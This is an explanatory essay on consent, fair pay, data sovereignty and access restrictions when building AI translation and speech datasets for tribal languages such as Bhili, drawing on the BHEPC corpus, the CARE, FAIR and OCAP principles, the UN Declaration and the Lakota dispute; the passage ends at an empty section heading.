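# Collecting data in endangered tribal languages for AI: consent, fair pay and restricted access

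## What these datasets are and why permission is at issue

A language dataset for artificial intelligence is a collection of text or recorded speech that developers use to train or test a model. For English or Hindi, developers can take most of this material from websites, books and broadcasts. Little such material exists in many tribal languages, so research teams ask speakers to translate sentences, read aloud into a microphone or correct machine-drafted text. The speakers and their wider community then have a stake in what happens to the dataset, and the team has to settle who can agree to the work and on what terms.

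A parallel corpus is a set of sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. To train a translation system, engineers give it a sentence in one language, compare its output with the matching translation, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the correct version more probable. After many thousands of pairs, the model has learned a lot of vocabulary, word endings and word order without anyone writing down a grammar. A speech corpus pairs recordings with written transcripts, and developers use it to build systems that turn speech into text or text into speech. A benchmark is a fixed test set with reference answers that researchers use to score and compare models. It is usually much smaller than a training corpus and has to be kept out of the training data, because a good score isn't evidence of ability if the model has already seen the answers.

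According to *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025), a background paper from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, languages such as Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi have traditionally relied on oral transmission and lack digital text. Bhili, spoken in western and central India, shows the effect on AI systems. In *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, a paper on neural machine translation from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten multilingual models and reported that none had originally been trained on Bhili. IndicTrans2 covers 22 Indian languages, mT5 covers 101 languages and NLLB-200 covers 200, but none of them includes Bhili. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator also left it out.

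Data in related languages is not an adequate substitute either. Bhili shares the Devanagari script with Hindi and much vocabulary with Gujarati, but even after training on Bhili sentences, the best model still included Hindi and Gujarati words in its output. It missed *johar*, the greeting Bhili speakers use at any hour of the day, and used Hindi phrasing instead. Developers need more sentences from people who speak the language to improve the results.

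### Tribal, Indigenous, endangered, low-resource

"Tribal" and "Indigenous" describe a people, while "endangered" and "low-resource" describe the condition of a language. Writers on this subject often use the four words interchangeably, but a project that confuses them may ask the wrong people for permission or give the wrong reasons for a restriction.

A tribal language is the language of a community that a state recognises as tribal or that considers itself tribal. In India, "tribal" usually refers to the Scheduled Tribes, communities that the government lists under the constitution for special protection. "Indigenous" is a broader term, and the people it covers are harder to count. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes Indigenous peoples as having continuity with their pre-colonial societies and seeking to pass on their own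 cultures, knowledge and ties to territory. It puts their number at over 370 million in more than 90 countries. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Kukutai and Taylor, 2016) prefers an estimate of 302 million in about 70 countries and considers a definitive figure probably unknowable.

An endangered language is one that fewer and fewer parents pass on to their children. A low-resource language is one with little digital data for training or testing models, however many people speak it. The two often occur together, but a language can be one without the other.

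It is hard to say whether Bhili is endangered. Singh and colleagues report about 13 million speakers across Rajasthan, Gujarat, Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, but cite its "endangered status" as a reason for limiting access to their data. However, *Bhili*, an entry in the digital archive of the Central Institute of Indian Languages (CIIL), a government body in Mysuru, calls it "a Stable language". CIIL also runs India's scheme for documenting endangered languages, which concentrates on those with fewer than 10,000 speakers.

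Speaker numbers do not settle whether a language is endangered, though. The Indian census counts as a speaker anyone who gave the language as their mother tongue, as the People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011* explains, so its figures don't show whether speakers' children use the language. *Statement 1*, the 2011 census table of languages and mother tongues, also combines 17 named mother tongues in its total of 10,413,637 people under "Bhili/Bhilodi". Some 3.2 million people named Bhili or Bhilodi itself, 3.4 million Wagdi, just under a million Barel and about 750,000 Bhilali. The census grouped 1,369 mother tongues into 121 languages in this way, and The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* quotes the judgement that many of these mother tongues would count as separate languages by linguistic standards. The Delhi corpus covers one variety, from the Jhabua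 region of Madhya Pradesh, and a single variety could well be declining within a group that is holding steady.

Singh and colleagues do not make that argument, however, and they give no figures on whether children in Jhabua still learn Bhili. Their introduction attributes the endangerment of India's tribal languages to a scarcity of digitised resources, but that scarcity is what "low-resource" means. The published evidence shows that Bhili is tribal and low-resource, but does not yet establish that it is endangered. Calling a language endangered adds urgency to a project, which makes it harder to seek consent carefully. Getting permission is also a quite different problem for a language with forty elderly speakers than for one with millions of speakers across four states and no obvious single body to approach.

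### The Bhili-Hindi-English Parallel Corpus

The corpus, known as BHEPC, raises nearly every question that a project of this kind has to answer. Singh and colleagues described it in November 2025 as the first and largest parallel corpus for Bhili. It holds 110,000 sentences in Bhili, Hindi and English, split into 108,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. It is part of Adi Vaani, a platform of India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs for translating tribal languages. The ministry's project and the state-run Tribal Research Institute in Bhopal enabled the team to hire translators and buy computing, and officials from both bodies helped coordinate the data collection.

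The team took most of its Hindi source sentences from the Bharat Parallel Corpus Collection, an existing public collection, and the rest from legislative assembly speeches, the PMIndia corpus of government text, and school textbooks. An average of 10 professional translators worked from May 2024 to March 2025, for a reported total of 27,000 hours, or about 2,700 each. They translated a seed set of 80,000 sentences into Bhili by hand. The team then fine-tuned models on that set until it considered their output reliable, used them to draft more Bhili sentences, and had native speakers correct the drafts (post-editing). Subtracting the seed set from the final total suggests that about 30,000 sentences were produced this way, though later filtering makes the exact number uncertain.

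The team produced the English by machine, running the Hindi sentences through IndicTrans2. Ten bilingual experts then spent two weeks reviewing a sample of the output and correcting critical errors, and the team discarded about 1.6% of sentence pairs for mistranslation or misalignment. The English-Bhili half of the corpus therefore pairs Bhili speakers' work with machine translations, each made separately from the same Hindi sentence. Singh and colleagues call the whole corpus "gold-standard", but the term fits the Hindi-Bhili pairs far better, and even some of those contain corrected machine drafts.

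Cleaning the data also involved choices about the language. The team dropped sentences shorter than 6 words or longer than 80, about 4.3% of the total, and removed 1,867 near-duplicates. Because Bhili has no standard spelling, the team also merged over 1,200 variant forms using a lexicon that native speakers had compiled. The team's spelling rules favour local forms over Hindi ones, so "school" appears as *iskul*. That choice seems sensible, and speakers helped make it. But the spelling used in the first large corpus of a mostly oral language may carry over into every system that developers later train on it, so people outside the translation team might reasonably want a say in the decision.

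The ethics statement has one sentence on consent: "We have obtained the consent from all the language experts." It leaves out what the experts agreed to, whether they could withdraw, and whether anyone told them that their first 80,000 sentences would train the model whose drafts the speakers then corrected. The statement describes annotators' pay as "competitive monthly remuneration" in line with prevailing government standards but gives no amount. The translators may have signed detailed forms and earned good salaries, but the statement has too little detail for a reader to tell.

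Researchers and institutions may request the corpus for academic and non-commercial purposes. Singh and colleagues give three reasons for this limit: the cultural sensitivity of the Bhili language, its endangered status, and their own continuing research. Endangerment is a weak reason, as the CIIL entry shows. Continuing research is an ordinary reason to hold back data, but it protects the team. Cultural sensitivity is the most interesting reason, because the text is largely news, textbooks and official speeches that were already public in Hindi. If the corpus is sensitive, it must be because of the Bhili wording itself or the folklore, oral narratives and local songs that the team plans to add.

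The restriction is also in tension with other parts of the same paper. An appendix calls BHEPC "the first publicly available resource for Bhili", and the team had already run Bhili test sentences through commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

Singh and colleagues repeatedly describe the BHEPC corpus as "community-driven". A community-engaged project involves members of the language community without necessarily giving them the power to decide. BHEPC fits this description because Bhili speakers translated, corrected and evaluated the sentences. In a community-led project, the community, or a body it recognises, directs the work and decides how others may use the data. In their acknowledgements, Singh and colleagues thank a ministry, a state research institute and the translators, but they mention no Bhil council, assembly or association with a say over the release.

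### From collected recordings to data sovereignty

Suspicion of outside collectors is much older than AI. For generations, linguists and anthropologists have recorded the words, stories and songs of Indigenous peoples, and they generally took the notebooks and tapes away with them. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2020 that in mainstream research the data belonged to the researcher. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions still hold most data about Indigenous peoples. A speaker's grandchildren might have to apply to a distant archive to hear a recording, if they knew it existed. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) adds that collectors often obtained cultural material under duress and with questionable consent, and that much Indigenous data is now mislabelled or buried in larger collections that other people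 control. The institutions may not know what they hold either. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that universities in New Zealand have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data in their systems, so they do not know how much they have. Once such material is online, developers can copy it into a training set without asking anyone. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which bars unauthorised data mining of its material, once demanded that AI repositories delete data that others had improperly extracted.

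Indigenous scholars and organisations have responded to this history with the idea of Indigenous data sovereignty. Kukutai and Taylor's book on the subject grew out of a workshop in Canberra in July 2015, when "data sovereignty" usually referred to disputes between states and multinational companies over legal jurisdiction. They applied the term to the inherent rights and interests of Indigenous peoples in the collection, ownership and application of data about their people, ways of life and territories. Later definitions are sometimes stronger. *Competing interests*, an article on digital health, quotes one based on the right "to own, control, access and possess data that derive from them", which echoes the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access, possession) that First Nations in Canada drew up in the 1990s. Brown and colleagues treat it as a question of jurisdiction and hold that data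 should be subject to the laws of the people they concern, wherever the data are stored.

All these versions hold that the right belongs to a people as well as to individuals. In Kukutai and Taylor's book, the sociologist Matthew Snipp sets three preconditions: Indigenous peoples decide who counts among them, the data reflect their interests and priorities, and tribal communities determine who has access. An individual translator's signature cannot satisfy any of these. A Bhili speaker can agree to be paid for translating a textbook, and can perhaps give up any personal claim to the sentences, but it is much less clear that one speaker, or ten, can consent for everyone else whose language the model will produce.

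Those who framed data sovereignty intended it to cover language. Their main legal reference is the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which they read as confirming control over cultural heritage embedded in languages. Azin and colleagues found the same view among their Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic, who counted the endangered dialect Inuinnaqtun and its terms among the things that data sovereignty covers. A sceptic may object that nobody owns a language, and that a Bhili translation of a news bulletin is no more Indigenous knowledge than the Hindi original. The objection has some force, since a rule that let any group veto others' use of its vocabulary would be unworkable and would bind the group's own members too. But the claim is narrower than that, because it applies to organised collections of a people's speech that outsiders commission and then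 control, not to everyday use of the words.

### CARE and FAIR

The usual standard for judging such claims is the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance is an international network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups, and the principles came out of a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana.

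Collective benefit means that people should design data systems so that Indigenous peoples gain from the data and any value created reaches their communities equitably. Authority to control includes "collective and individual rights to free, prior, and informed consent" in both the collection and the use of data. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) usually refers to collective consent, which is a people's agreement, given without pressure, before the work starts and with knowledge of what it involves. Individual consent is one person's agreement to take part after learning the purpose, uses, risks and rights involved. Authority to control also requires that Indigenous communities have access to the data and take an active lead in deciding who else does.

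Under the responsibility principle, anyone who works with the data has a duty to publish evidence of how its use supports the people concerned, and to help build data skills and infrastructure within the community. Under the ethics principle, Indigenous rights and wellbeing are the primary concern at every stage, and harms and benefits are judged from the community's own perspective. The ethics principle also covers later uses of the data. The metadata, the descriptive record that accompanies a dataset, should state the data's origin and purpose and any limits or consent conditions on reuse.

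CARE was a response to the older and better-known FAIR principles. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) proposed that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. They complained that scientists waste weeks finding and converting datasets, and they particularly emphasised making data usable by software without human help. In practice, following the principles means using permanent identifiers, rich metadata, standard formats and clear licences. This benefits a language with almost no digital presence, because nobody can build anything with a corpus they cannot find or read.

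FAIR data need not be open, though people often assume they must be. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that sensitive data can reach a high degree of FAIRness even if the holder withholds them, provided the holder publishes a good description and clear rules for access. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objected that FAIR concentrates on the characteristics of data and ignores differences of power and the history of how people collected the data. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a researcher can make a dataset FAIR alone, whereas CARE requires dealing with the people concerned. They wanted projects to apply both, with data "as open as determined by Indigenous communities". They also warned that if developers leave out Indigenous data because they find them too much trouble, the systems they build will not serve Indigenous people.

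CARE is an imperfect yardstick because it is high-level guidance with no force of law and does not say who speaks for a people. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that no process existed for assessing whether a research project met it, although the Global Indigenous Data Alliance has since pointed users to a "maturity model" for this purpose. CARE has its roots in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, where treaties or recognised tribal governments often determine who has authority. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) therefore treats CARE as a minimum standard and asks projects to put local frameworks first where they exist. Its list of such frameworks has an Asia-wide entry but none specific to India. It recommends CARE as a starting point for communities without rules of their own, and it extends the principles to data already collected, so they cover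 a corpus finished in March 2025.

The FAIR and CARE principles lead to different assessments of BHEPC. Access on request is compatible with FAIR if the team publishes the conditions and the procedure, but the availability statement names the permitted purposes but not who decides or by what criteria. The restriction does less to satisfy CARE than it seems to, because limiting access does not in itself give a community authority over it. As far as the published statements show, the researchers control access. They offer the corpus to "researchers and institutions", which leaves it unclear whether a Bhili-speaking schoolteacher in Jhabua could obtain a copy.

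## Deciding who can authorise the work

Singh and colleagues report consent from the translators who produced the Bhili corpus, but no agreement by anyone on behalf of Bhili speakers as a people. To get that second agreement, a project must find a body entitled to give it before anyone translates or records a sentence. Once the files exist, the team holds them, a funder is waiting for results, and a community that objects can only ask for the files back. The project and the community's representatives should also agree at the start who will own the data. Otherwise, copyright law or the university's policy will usually determine ownership, rarely in the community's favour.

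Deciding who can authorise the work is harder in some communities than in others. Some tribes have a government and a research code. Some languages are spoken across several states by people with no common authority, and some communities are divided over whether the work should happen.

### Free, prior and informed consent

International law has no agreed definition of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), but its three adjectives have widely used practical meanings. "Free" rules out manipulation as well as coercion, so a team should be careful about telling speakers that their language will die without the project. "Prior" means early enough for people to consult one another in their own way. A village assembly that meets every few months cannot respond to a proposal due to a funder in three weeks.

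To give informed consent, people need to know the project's nature, size, pace and scope, and whether anyone can reverse it. Reversibility is the biggest difference between AI and older language work. An archive can withdraw a tape and a developer can delete a recording, but the recording still influences any model already trained on it. The reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the recording.

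Consent also implies that people can refuse. A meeting where officials explain a settled plan and take questions is only a consultation, however many people attend.

The United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023) notes a continuing debate over whether to class FPIC as a right, a principle or a safeguard. The choice matters in practice because a people can complain that someone violated a right, whereas a safeguard can become just a procedure that a project applies to itself and then reports as complete.

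### What the UN Declaration asks of states

The main international text is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations (2007) adopted as "a standard of achievement". Four of its articles are most relevant to deciding who may authorise a language dataset.

| Article | What it gives Indigenous peoples | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The right to practise and revitalise their cultural traditions, including literature | Provide redress for cultural and intellectual property that others took without FPIC or against a people's own laws and customs |
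| 18 | The right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures | No separate duty |
| 19 | Consultation through their own representative institutions | Consult in good faith to obtain FPIC before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them |
| 31 | The right to control and protect their heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over it | Take effective measures, together with the peoples concerned, to recognise and protect this right |

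Only Articles 11 and 19 mention FPIC. Article 31 comes closest to describing control over a corpus of stories or songs, but it has no consent clause and does not name languages. Article 13 covers the right to revitalise, use and pass on languages and writing systems. Reading the Declaration as requiring FPIC for every language dataset therefore means combining several articles, which is reasonable and which UN experts now favour. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, counts language as Indigenous data and applies FPIC to data collection "at all levels".

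The duties in all these articles fall on states. When a ministry decides to build a national collection of tribal-language recordings, it arguably takes an administrative measure under Article 19. A company that pays speakers to translate sentences does not take such a measure, nor does a university laboratory acting on its own. Article 11 covers property regardless of who took it, but each state has to create its own means of redress.

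The Declaration isn't a treaty, even for states. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *108th plenary meeting* (2007), Nepal's delegate explained a vote in favour by calling the text guidelines that create no binding legal or political obligations. Turkey's delegate also said it was not legally binding. But Namibia's delegate said the argument that the text did not bind anyone "did not appeal to us", because Namibia takes its obligations seriously.

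The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advises private companies to recognise Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over data collected from them. It also advises states and the private sector to ensure that AI work adheres to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). This advice is not binding, and the Mechanism has no power to enforce it. The same study reports that many states have yet to put FPIC into national law. In Russia, some large mining companies have adopted policies in line with FPIC, while many smaller firms often skip consultation altogether. AI developers have no obvious reason to behave better than mining companies when compliance is voluntary. A company or university is bound by national law, the law of the tribe on whose land it works, its funder's conditions and any contract it signs.

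### A tribe with a government and a research code

In the United States, several of these rules can apply to one project. The country has 575 federally recognised tribes, so there can be as many approaches to AI, according to Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute in the Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*. A team therefore has to find out what the tribe it is working with requires.

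*Tribalizing linguistic inquiry*, by Joseph Dupris, a linguist and citizen of the Klamath Tribes of Oregon and California, describes how language research is authorised. Research on a tribe's land or with its citizens needs approval from the tribe as well as from the university's institutional review board, the committee that checks research ethics. The tribe may have its own review board, or the tribal council may decide. The two reviews protect different interests. University boards grew out of the 1979 Belmont Report on unethical research and are meant to protect individual human subjects. They often exempt linguistic fieldwork. They also tend not to count work on old archive material as human-subjects research, so a team could train a model on digitised field notes from the 1930s without any ethics board asking what the tribe thinks.

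Some funders and universities have begun to close this gap. Dupris reports that the National Science Foundation revised its grant rules in 2024 to cover proposals that may affect tribal resources or interests, explicitly including languages. It will not fund such a proposal without prior written approval from an official the tribe has designated. The policy for Arizona's public universities goes further in one respect, since it commits researchers to follow tribal laws and acknowledges that rules protecting individuals may not protect the tribe.

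Dupris's own work shows the double review in practice. In 2016 the Klamath Tribes authorised Dupris to distribute surveys and record conversations at a three-day language workshop. Dupris told participants that a summary would appear in print, and promised not to publish anyone's words without express permission and a chance to revise them. Tribal approval was enough for Dupris to run a larger workshop in 2017, but not to publish the results, because the university board had not cleared the application in time. Dupris told participants that the results would not go to a general audience.

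This is the easiest of the three situations, but it still has gaps. The National Science Foundation's rule covers only its own grants and federally recognised tribes, so it does not apply to a company that spends its own money and recruits speakers online, or to a tribe without federal recognition. A tribal government may also ignore some of its own citizens. Dupris concedes that not all tribes are open to participatory government, and leaves it to their citizens to change that. An outside team has no standing to make that change, but it can ensure that a council's approval never obliges an individual speaker to take part.

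First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles, which set out what a community should be able to demand of anyone holding its data. Ownership means that a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of a project, from the first proposal to the disposal of the files. Access means that the community can see and use its data wherever they are, and can decide who else may. Possession is physical custody. A First Nation may formally own a speech corpus, but if the only copy is on a university server, it depends on the university's goodwill to enforce that ownership.

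OCAP belongs to First Nations and is not a general Canadian standard. Inuit organisations have a National Inuit Strategy on Research, which asserts Inuit rights to access, own and control data collected about them. The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples cites the Inuit national health survey as a case of full control, because Inuit governing bodies decided to hold it and Inuit organisations run every phase. A dataset team that wants to describe its work as community-led could check its work against that survey.

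### A language with no single authority

Bhili speakers are spread over four states and have no equivalent of a tribal council that could approve a corpus for all of them. A project can still seek collective consent, rather than rely on individual signatures alone, by asking the smaller bodies that do exist for more limited approvals.

One place to start is the gram sabha, the assembly of a village's registered voters. In the tribal areas that India's constitution lists for special administration, the Panchayats (Extension to Scheduled Areas) Act of 1996 gives it the power to safeguard its people's traditions, customs and cultural identity. The act does not mention language data, but an assembly that can protect customs is a plausible body to ask before a team records songs in a Jhabua village. Teachers' and writers' associations could advise on spelling and vocabulary, where a village assembly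 may have little to offer.

None of these bodies can speak for all Bhili speakers, so the consent required has to depend on the work. For translations of textbooks and news, agreement from assemblies where the translators live, together with public notice elsewhere, seems proportionate. Sacred narratives and ritual songs need the consent of the group that keeps them, and a neighbouring village should not be able to override that group's refusal. But one village's refusal should not stop another from translating a school reader.

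Release raises a harder problem, because a model trained on Jhabua speech will probably be labelled "Bhili" and reach speakers in Rajasthan and Gujarat whom nobody asked. A project should name the variety and the bodies that agreed, and consult more widely before offering the system under the language's general name. This is slower and more expensive than collecting signatures from ten translators. Consent will still be incomplete, and the project should say so in its documentation.

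### India's Tribal Research Institutes and the planned repository

Indian projects have usually gone through the government. Tribal Research Institutes are state-level bodies that study tribal communities, document their languages and culture, and supply evidence for policy. Speakers' words reach Adi Vaani mainly through these institutes. According to the government factsheet in IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026), native speakers contribute words, sentences and voice recordings through the institutes and through AdiKosh, the project's other contribution channel. Language experts check the material before developers train models on it. The target is around 100,000 sentence pairs and 100 hours of speech per language.

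The ministry is now expanding this system. It first convened a Working Group on Tribal Languages on 15 October 2026. The group's members come from institutions including CIIL, three Indian Institutes of Technology, four universities in the north-east and the Living Tongues Institute for Endangered Languages, according to Webindia123's *Ministry of Tribal Affairs convenes Working Group on Tribal Languages* (2026). The group will guide documentation, research and promotion of tribal languages across the country. Hindustan Times' *Centre plans national repository to preserve tribal languages* (2026) reports that the ministry also plans to make Adi Vaani the National Tribal Language Repository. According to an estimate presented to the group, more than 400 of India's 780 spoken languages are tribal or indigenous, so the group's decisions could affect many communities.

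By the time the group met, the institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences in ten languages and some 300 hours of speech. It is too late for the group to obtain prior consent for that material, although any consent it arranges could still govern what happens to the material next. The proposed framework covers a national baseline of languages, language technology and education, among other areas, and promisingly includes "community-led documentation of oral traditions". But consent and ownership are not among the headings, and Webindia123 lists no tribal council or assembly among the member institutions. Individual members may well be tribal, and community language practitioners attended the meeting, but attending as an expert does not give someone the authority to act on behalf of a people.

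At the meeting, K. Sreenivasa Rao, a former secretary of India's national academy of letters, proposed district-level community resource groups with trained tribal youth as researchers. As reported, the proposal gives these groups a research role. They would also provide much of the authority that Bhili lacks if local assemblies chose their members and the groups could turn down projects.

### Whether a state institute can stand in for a community

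The ministry's secretary, Ranjana Chopra, called the institutes "the voices of tribal communities" at a national workshop in July 2026 (Government of Odisha, *Bhubaneswar Declaration adopted as National Workshop on Strengthening Tribal Research Institutes concludes*, 2026). There is a serious case for treating them that way. They have offices, staff and working relationships with speakers, and they answer to elected state governments. No Bhil body of comparable reach is available to sign a contract or keep an archive running for decades. If every project had to build a representative council first, speakers of languages with few resources might wait years for tools they want now. The union tribal affairs minister, Jual Oram, has told the institutes that they have a "crucial responsibility to engage with communities".

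One argument against letting the institutes authorise the work is that tribal peoples do not appoint them. Articles 18 and 19 of the Declaration refer to representatives whom a people choose and to the people's own institutions, and a state government's research department is neither. The Government of Odisha's *National Workshop on Strengthening Tribal Research Institutes (TRIs) begins in Bhubaneswar* (2026) reports Chopra as saying that many of the institutes face problems of staffing, institutional capacity and domain expertise. In her closing speech the next day, where she called them the voices of tribal communities, she said they needed greater institutional and financial autonomy. Without it, they are badly placed to refuse a government project.

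There are two further objections to letting the institute in Bhopal authorise work on Bhili. It was a partner in the Delhi team's project, and a partner cannot also consent on behalf of the people whose data it is collecting. Its remit also covers only Madhya Pradesh, and most of India's Bhili speakers may well live outside the state.

The arguments for letting a state institute authorise the work are mostly about administration, and the objections are stronger on consent. An institute can convene assemblies, pay for interpreters, explain a proposal and store copies of the data. It could also sign for a community that had given it a mandate by a recorded decision, but without one its signature commits only the state.

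Indian officials may reply that the Declaration's standard does not apply in this way. India told the UN General Assembly that it voted for the text in 2007 on the understanding that "the entire population of India at the time of our independence" and its successors are indigenous. It also held that self-determination does not apply to a section of the people within a sovereign state. The Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, repeated its position on who is indigenous in its *Intervention of India at the 18th session of the Expert Mechanism* (2025), responding to the draft study on data. It complained that the study misrepresented India's position, and pointed to the country's constitutional and legal protections for tribal land, both collective and individual.

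If everyone in India is indigenous, Article 19 does not require a ministry to seek any particular group's separate consent. India based this position on the definition of indigenous peoples in the International Labour Organization's Convention 169. Indonesia's delegate made a similar argument at the same meeting, but pointed out that the convention has a second category, tribal peoples, who are set apart by distinct social and cultural conditions and by their own customs or special laws. The Scheduled Tribes fit that description closely. India has not ratified the convention, so this creates no legal duty, but India's argument about who is indigenous does not address claims based on tribal status.

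A team can ask communities directly without waiting for the government to recognise them as Indigenous. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) encourages UN bodies to engage with Indigenous peoples even in countries that do not officially recognise them. A university or company working in India can do the same, and can use the word "tribal" throughout if "Indigenous" would delay discussions.

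### A divided community and the Lakota dispute

Recognised governments do not guarantee agreement either. Lakota is spoken on several reservations in the northern United States, each with its own tribal government. Two linked organisations that produce teaching materials, the Lakota Language Consortium and The Language Conservancy, have come into conflict with several of these governments.

Dupris, who is partly of Cheyenne River Lakota descent, gives the tribes' side. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe passed several resolutions rejecting and banning the organisations over what Dupris calls unethical research practices. The Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe and the neighbouring Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate reaffirmed their exclusive ownership of traditional knowledge and resources. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe standardised its own writing system in response to one the organisations had created, which critics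 call the "Czech Orthography".

Dupris does not give the organisations' answer to these charges, and the resolutions alone are not enough to judge whether every charge was fair. Publishers in their position do have a case for holding copyright. Nobody can copyright a language, but whoever compiles a dictionary or writes a textbook normally holds the copyright in it, even if elders supplied the example sentences. Editing these books takes years of skilled work, and copyright lets a publisher stop others from reselling them. Speakers who want their grandchildren to have textbooks may also care more about getting them than about who owns them.

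The tribes' and the publisher's claims can both be valid, because tribal ownership covers the knowledge and copyright covers the book. A contract made at the start could have assigned the recordings to the tribe and licensed the publisher to use them, or fixed what the tribe would pay for the finished books. The remedies available after publication are much cruder. A ban can keep an organisation off a reservation, but it does not by itself return a recording or transfer a copyright. Rival spellings also cause problems for anyone who later builds a dataset, because they split a small body of text, and a developer who converts everything to one system favours one side of the spelling dispute.

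A team that arrives in a divided community should deal with each government separately and treat its decision as covering only its own citizens and territory. Permission from Rosebud, for example, would not cover Standing Rock. The team can leave out stories or recordings whose keepers object, and should record the disagreement in the dataset's documentation. But if one community objects to any machine producing its language, leaving out its recordings will not meet the objection, because the model will still produce Lakota. The defensible choices are then to wait or to build a tool restricted to the community that asked for it. Some speakers who want the technology will lose out, and the team should weigh that loss openly before it decides.

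### What the written agreement should settle

Dupris lists matters that an agreement with a tribe should address, among them dispute resolution, fees, control over whether the project continues, data ownership, publication rights and confidentiality. AI work adds trained models and later reuse. An agreement signed before collection starts should fix at least the following:

- which body is signing, how it reached its decision, and which speakers or places it does not represent;
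- what the data are for, including whether developers may train commercial models on them, and who must approve a new purpose;
- who owns the recordings, the translations, any word lists or spelling rules, and the trained models, with a separate answer for each;
- where the master copy will stay, and when the community will receive its own copy in a form it can use;
- who decides on requests for access, and who takes over if that body dissolves;
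- which stories, names or songs the team will not collect;
- what the project will pay the community as a body, apart from wages, and how they will divide any later income;
- who may read and correct publications before they appear, and whether they can stop one;
- how often the team will report in person to the council or assembly, and which local people it will employ;
- who can halt the work, what the team will then delete, and what it will be unable to undo;
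- whose law applies to a dispute, and who hears it.

The agreement to negotiate should come earlier still, and it should state that the community may refuse the whole project without giving reasons. Chopra told the Working Group that language matters for delivering welfare schemes to India's tribal communities, and a village that depends on those schemes may doubt that it can safely turn the ministry down. The refusal clause should therefore state that refusing will not affect any other service. Funders can pay for the consultation as a separate stage, so that the team does not lose its salaries if the community refuses.

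The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples suggests recording consultations on audio or video, with the parties' consent, and publishing information about them so that people can later check whether promises were kept. Refusals should be recorded in the same way, because otherwise the next team may assume that nobody has asked the community.

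## Obtaining informed consent from speakers and translators

A council or village assembly can agree to a project, but each speaker may still refuse to take part. The scope of a person's consent also depends on what the team told them. Someone who agrees to "help with research on our language" has not obviously agreed to let a company use their voice to build a talking assistant.

### A translator's work and a speaker's voice

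A translator who turns a Hindi news item into Bhili reveals little, because the content was already public and readers of the finished corpus can't tell who translated which line unless the team publishes names. The team should still tell translators what the text is for, especially if it will train a system that may later take over some of their work. A speaker who records a story reveals much more. People who know the speaker will recognise the voice, software can imitate it, and the story may concern a neighbour or belong to a clan.

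A speaker might reasonably agree to translate everyday sentences for a project but refuse to answer its questions about ritual. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked for both in *Annotated Speech Corpus for Low Resource Indian Languages*. They collected about 18 hours of speech from 40 speakers of Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi, who translated 369 Hindi sentences about daily life into their own languages and answered 39 questions about their rituals and traditions of birth, marriage and death. Even if all 40 speakers agreed to everything, they could not consent on behalf of the other people who share those rituals.

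Singh and colleagues report that the language experts who worked on the Bhili corpus, BHEPC, gave their consent. That consent most plausibly covers the translation work and the academic use named in the same statement. This could be enough for someone translating textbook sentences, provided the team explained the model training. But in one exercise, two translators each put the same 250 sentences into Bhili and rated each other's work, and the team published their level of agreement. That made them research subjects as well as employees, and a contract to translate doesn't obviously cover both roles.

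The team needs fresh consent from the storytellers and singers whose folklore and songs it is adding, because the translators cannot consent on their behalf.

### What people need to know before they agree

A team should first explain the purpose with an example people can picture, such as a phone program that writes down spoken Bhili. Model training is harder to explain, but the team might say that a computer finds patterns in thousands of sentences from many people until it can produce new ones, and that it may occasionally repeat something it was given.

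Speakers need a separate explanation of voice synthesis, because developers can use the same recordings to recognise speech or to produce it. A synthesis system may produce sentences the speaker never said in a voice like theirs, such as an advertisement or a political message. Playing a short example of a synthetic voice will probably explain this better than any consent form.

Speakers also need to know whether a company may make money from the recordings and whether strangers will be able to download them. "We will share the data with researchers" is too vague if the team plans to put the files on a public website. The team should name the institution that will hold the master copy, say who else will receive a copy and in which country, and leave the phone number of someone who speaks the language.

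Finally, the team has to tell speakers what it cannot undo, such as downloads by strangers and a recording's influence on models already trained. Speakers should hear this before they record anything, because it may lead them to refuse.

### What Indigenous leaders, teachers and activists said

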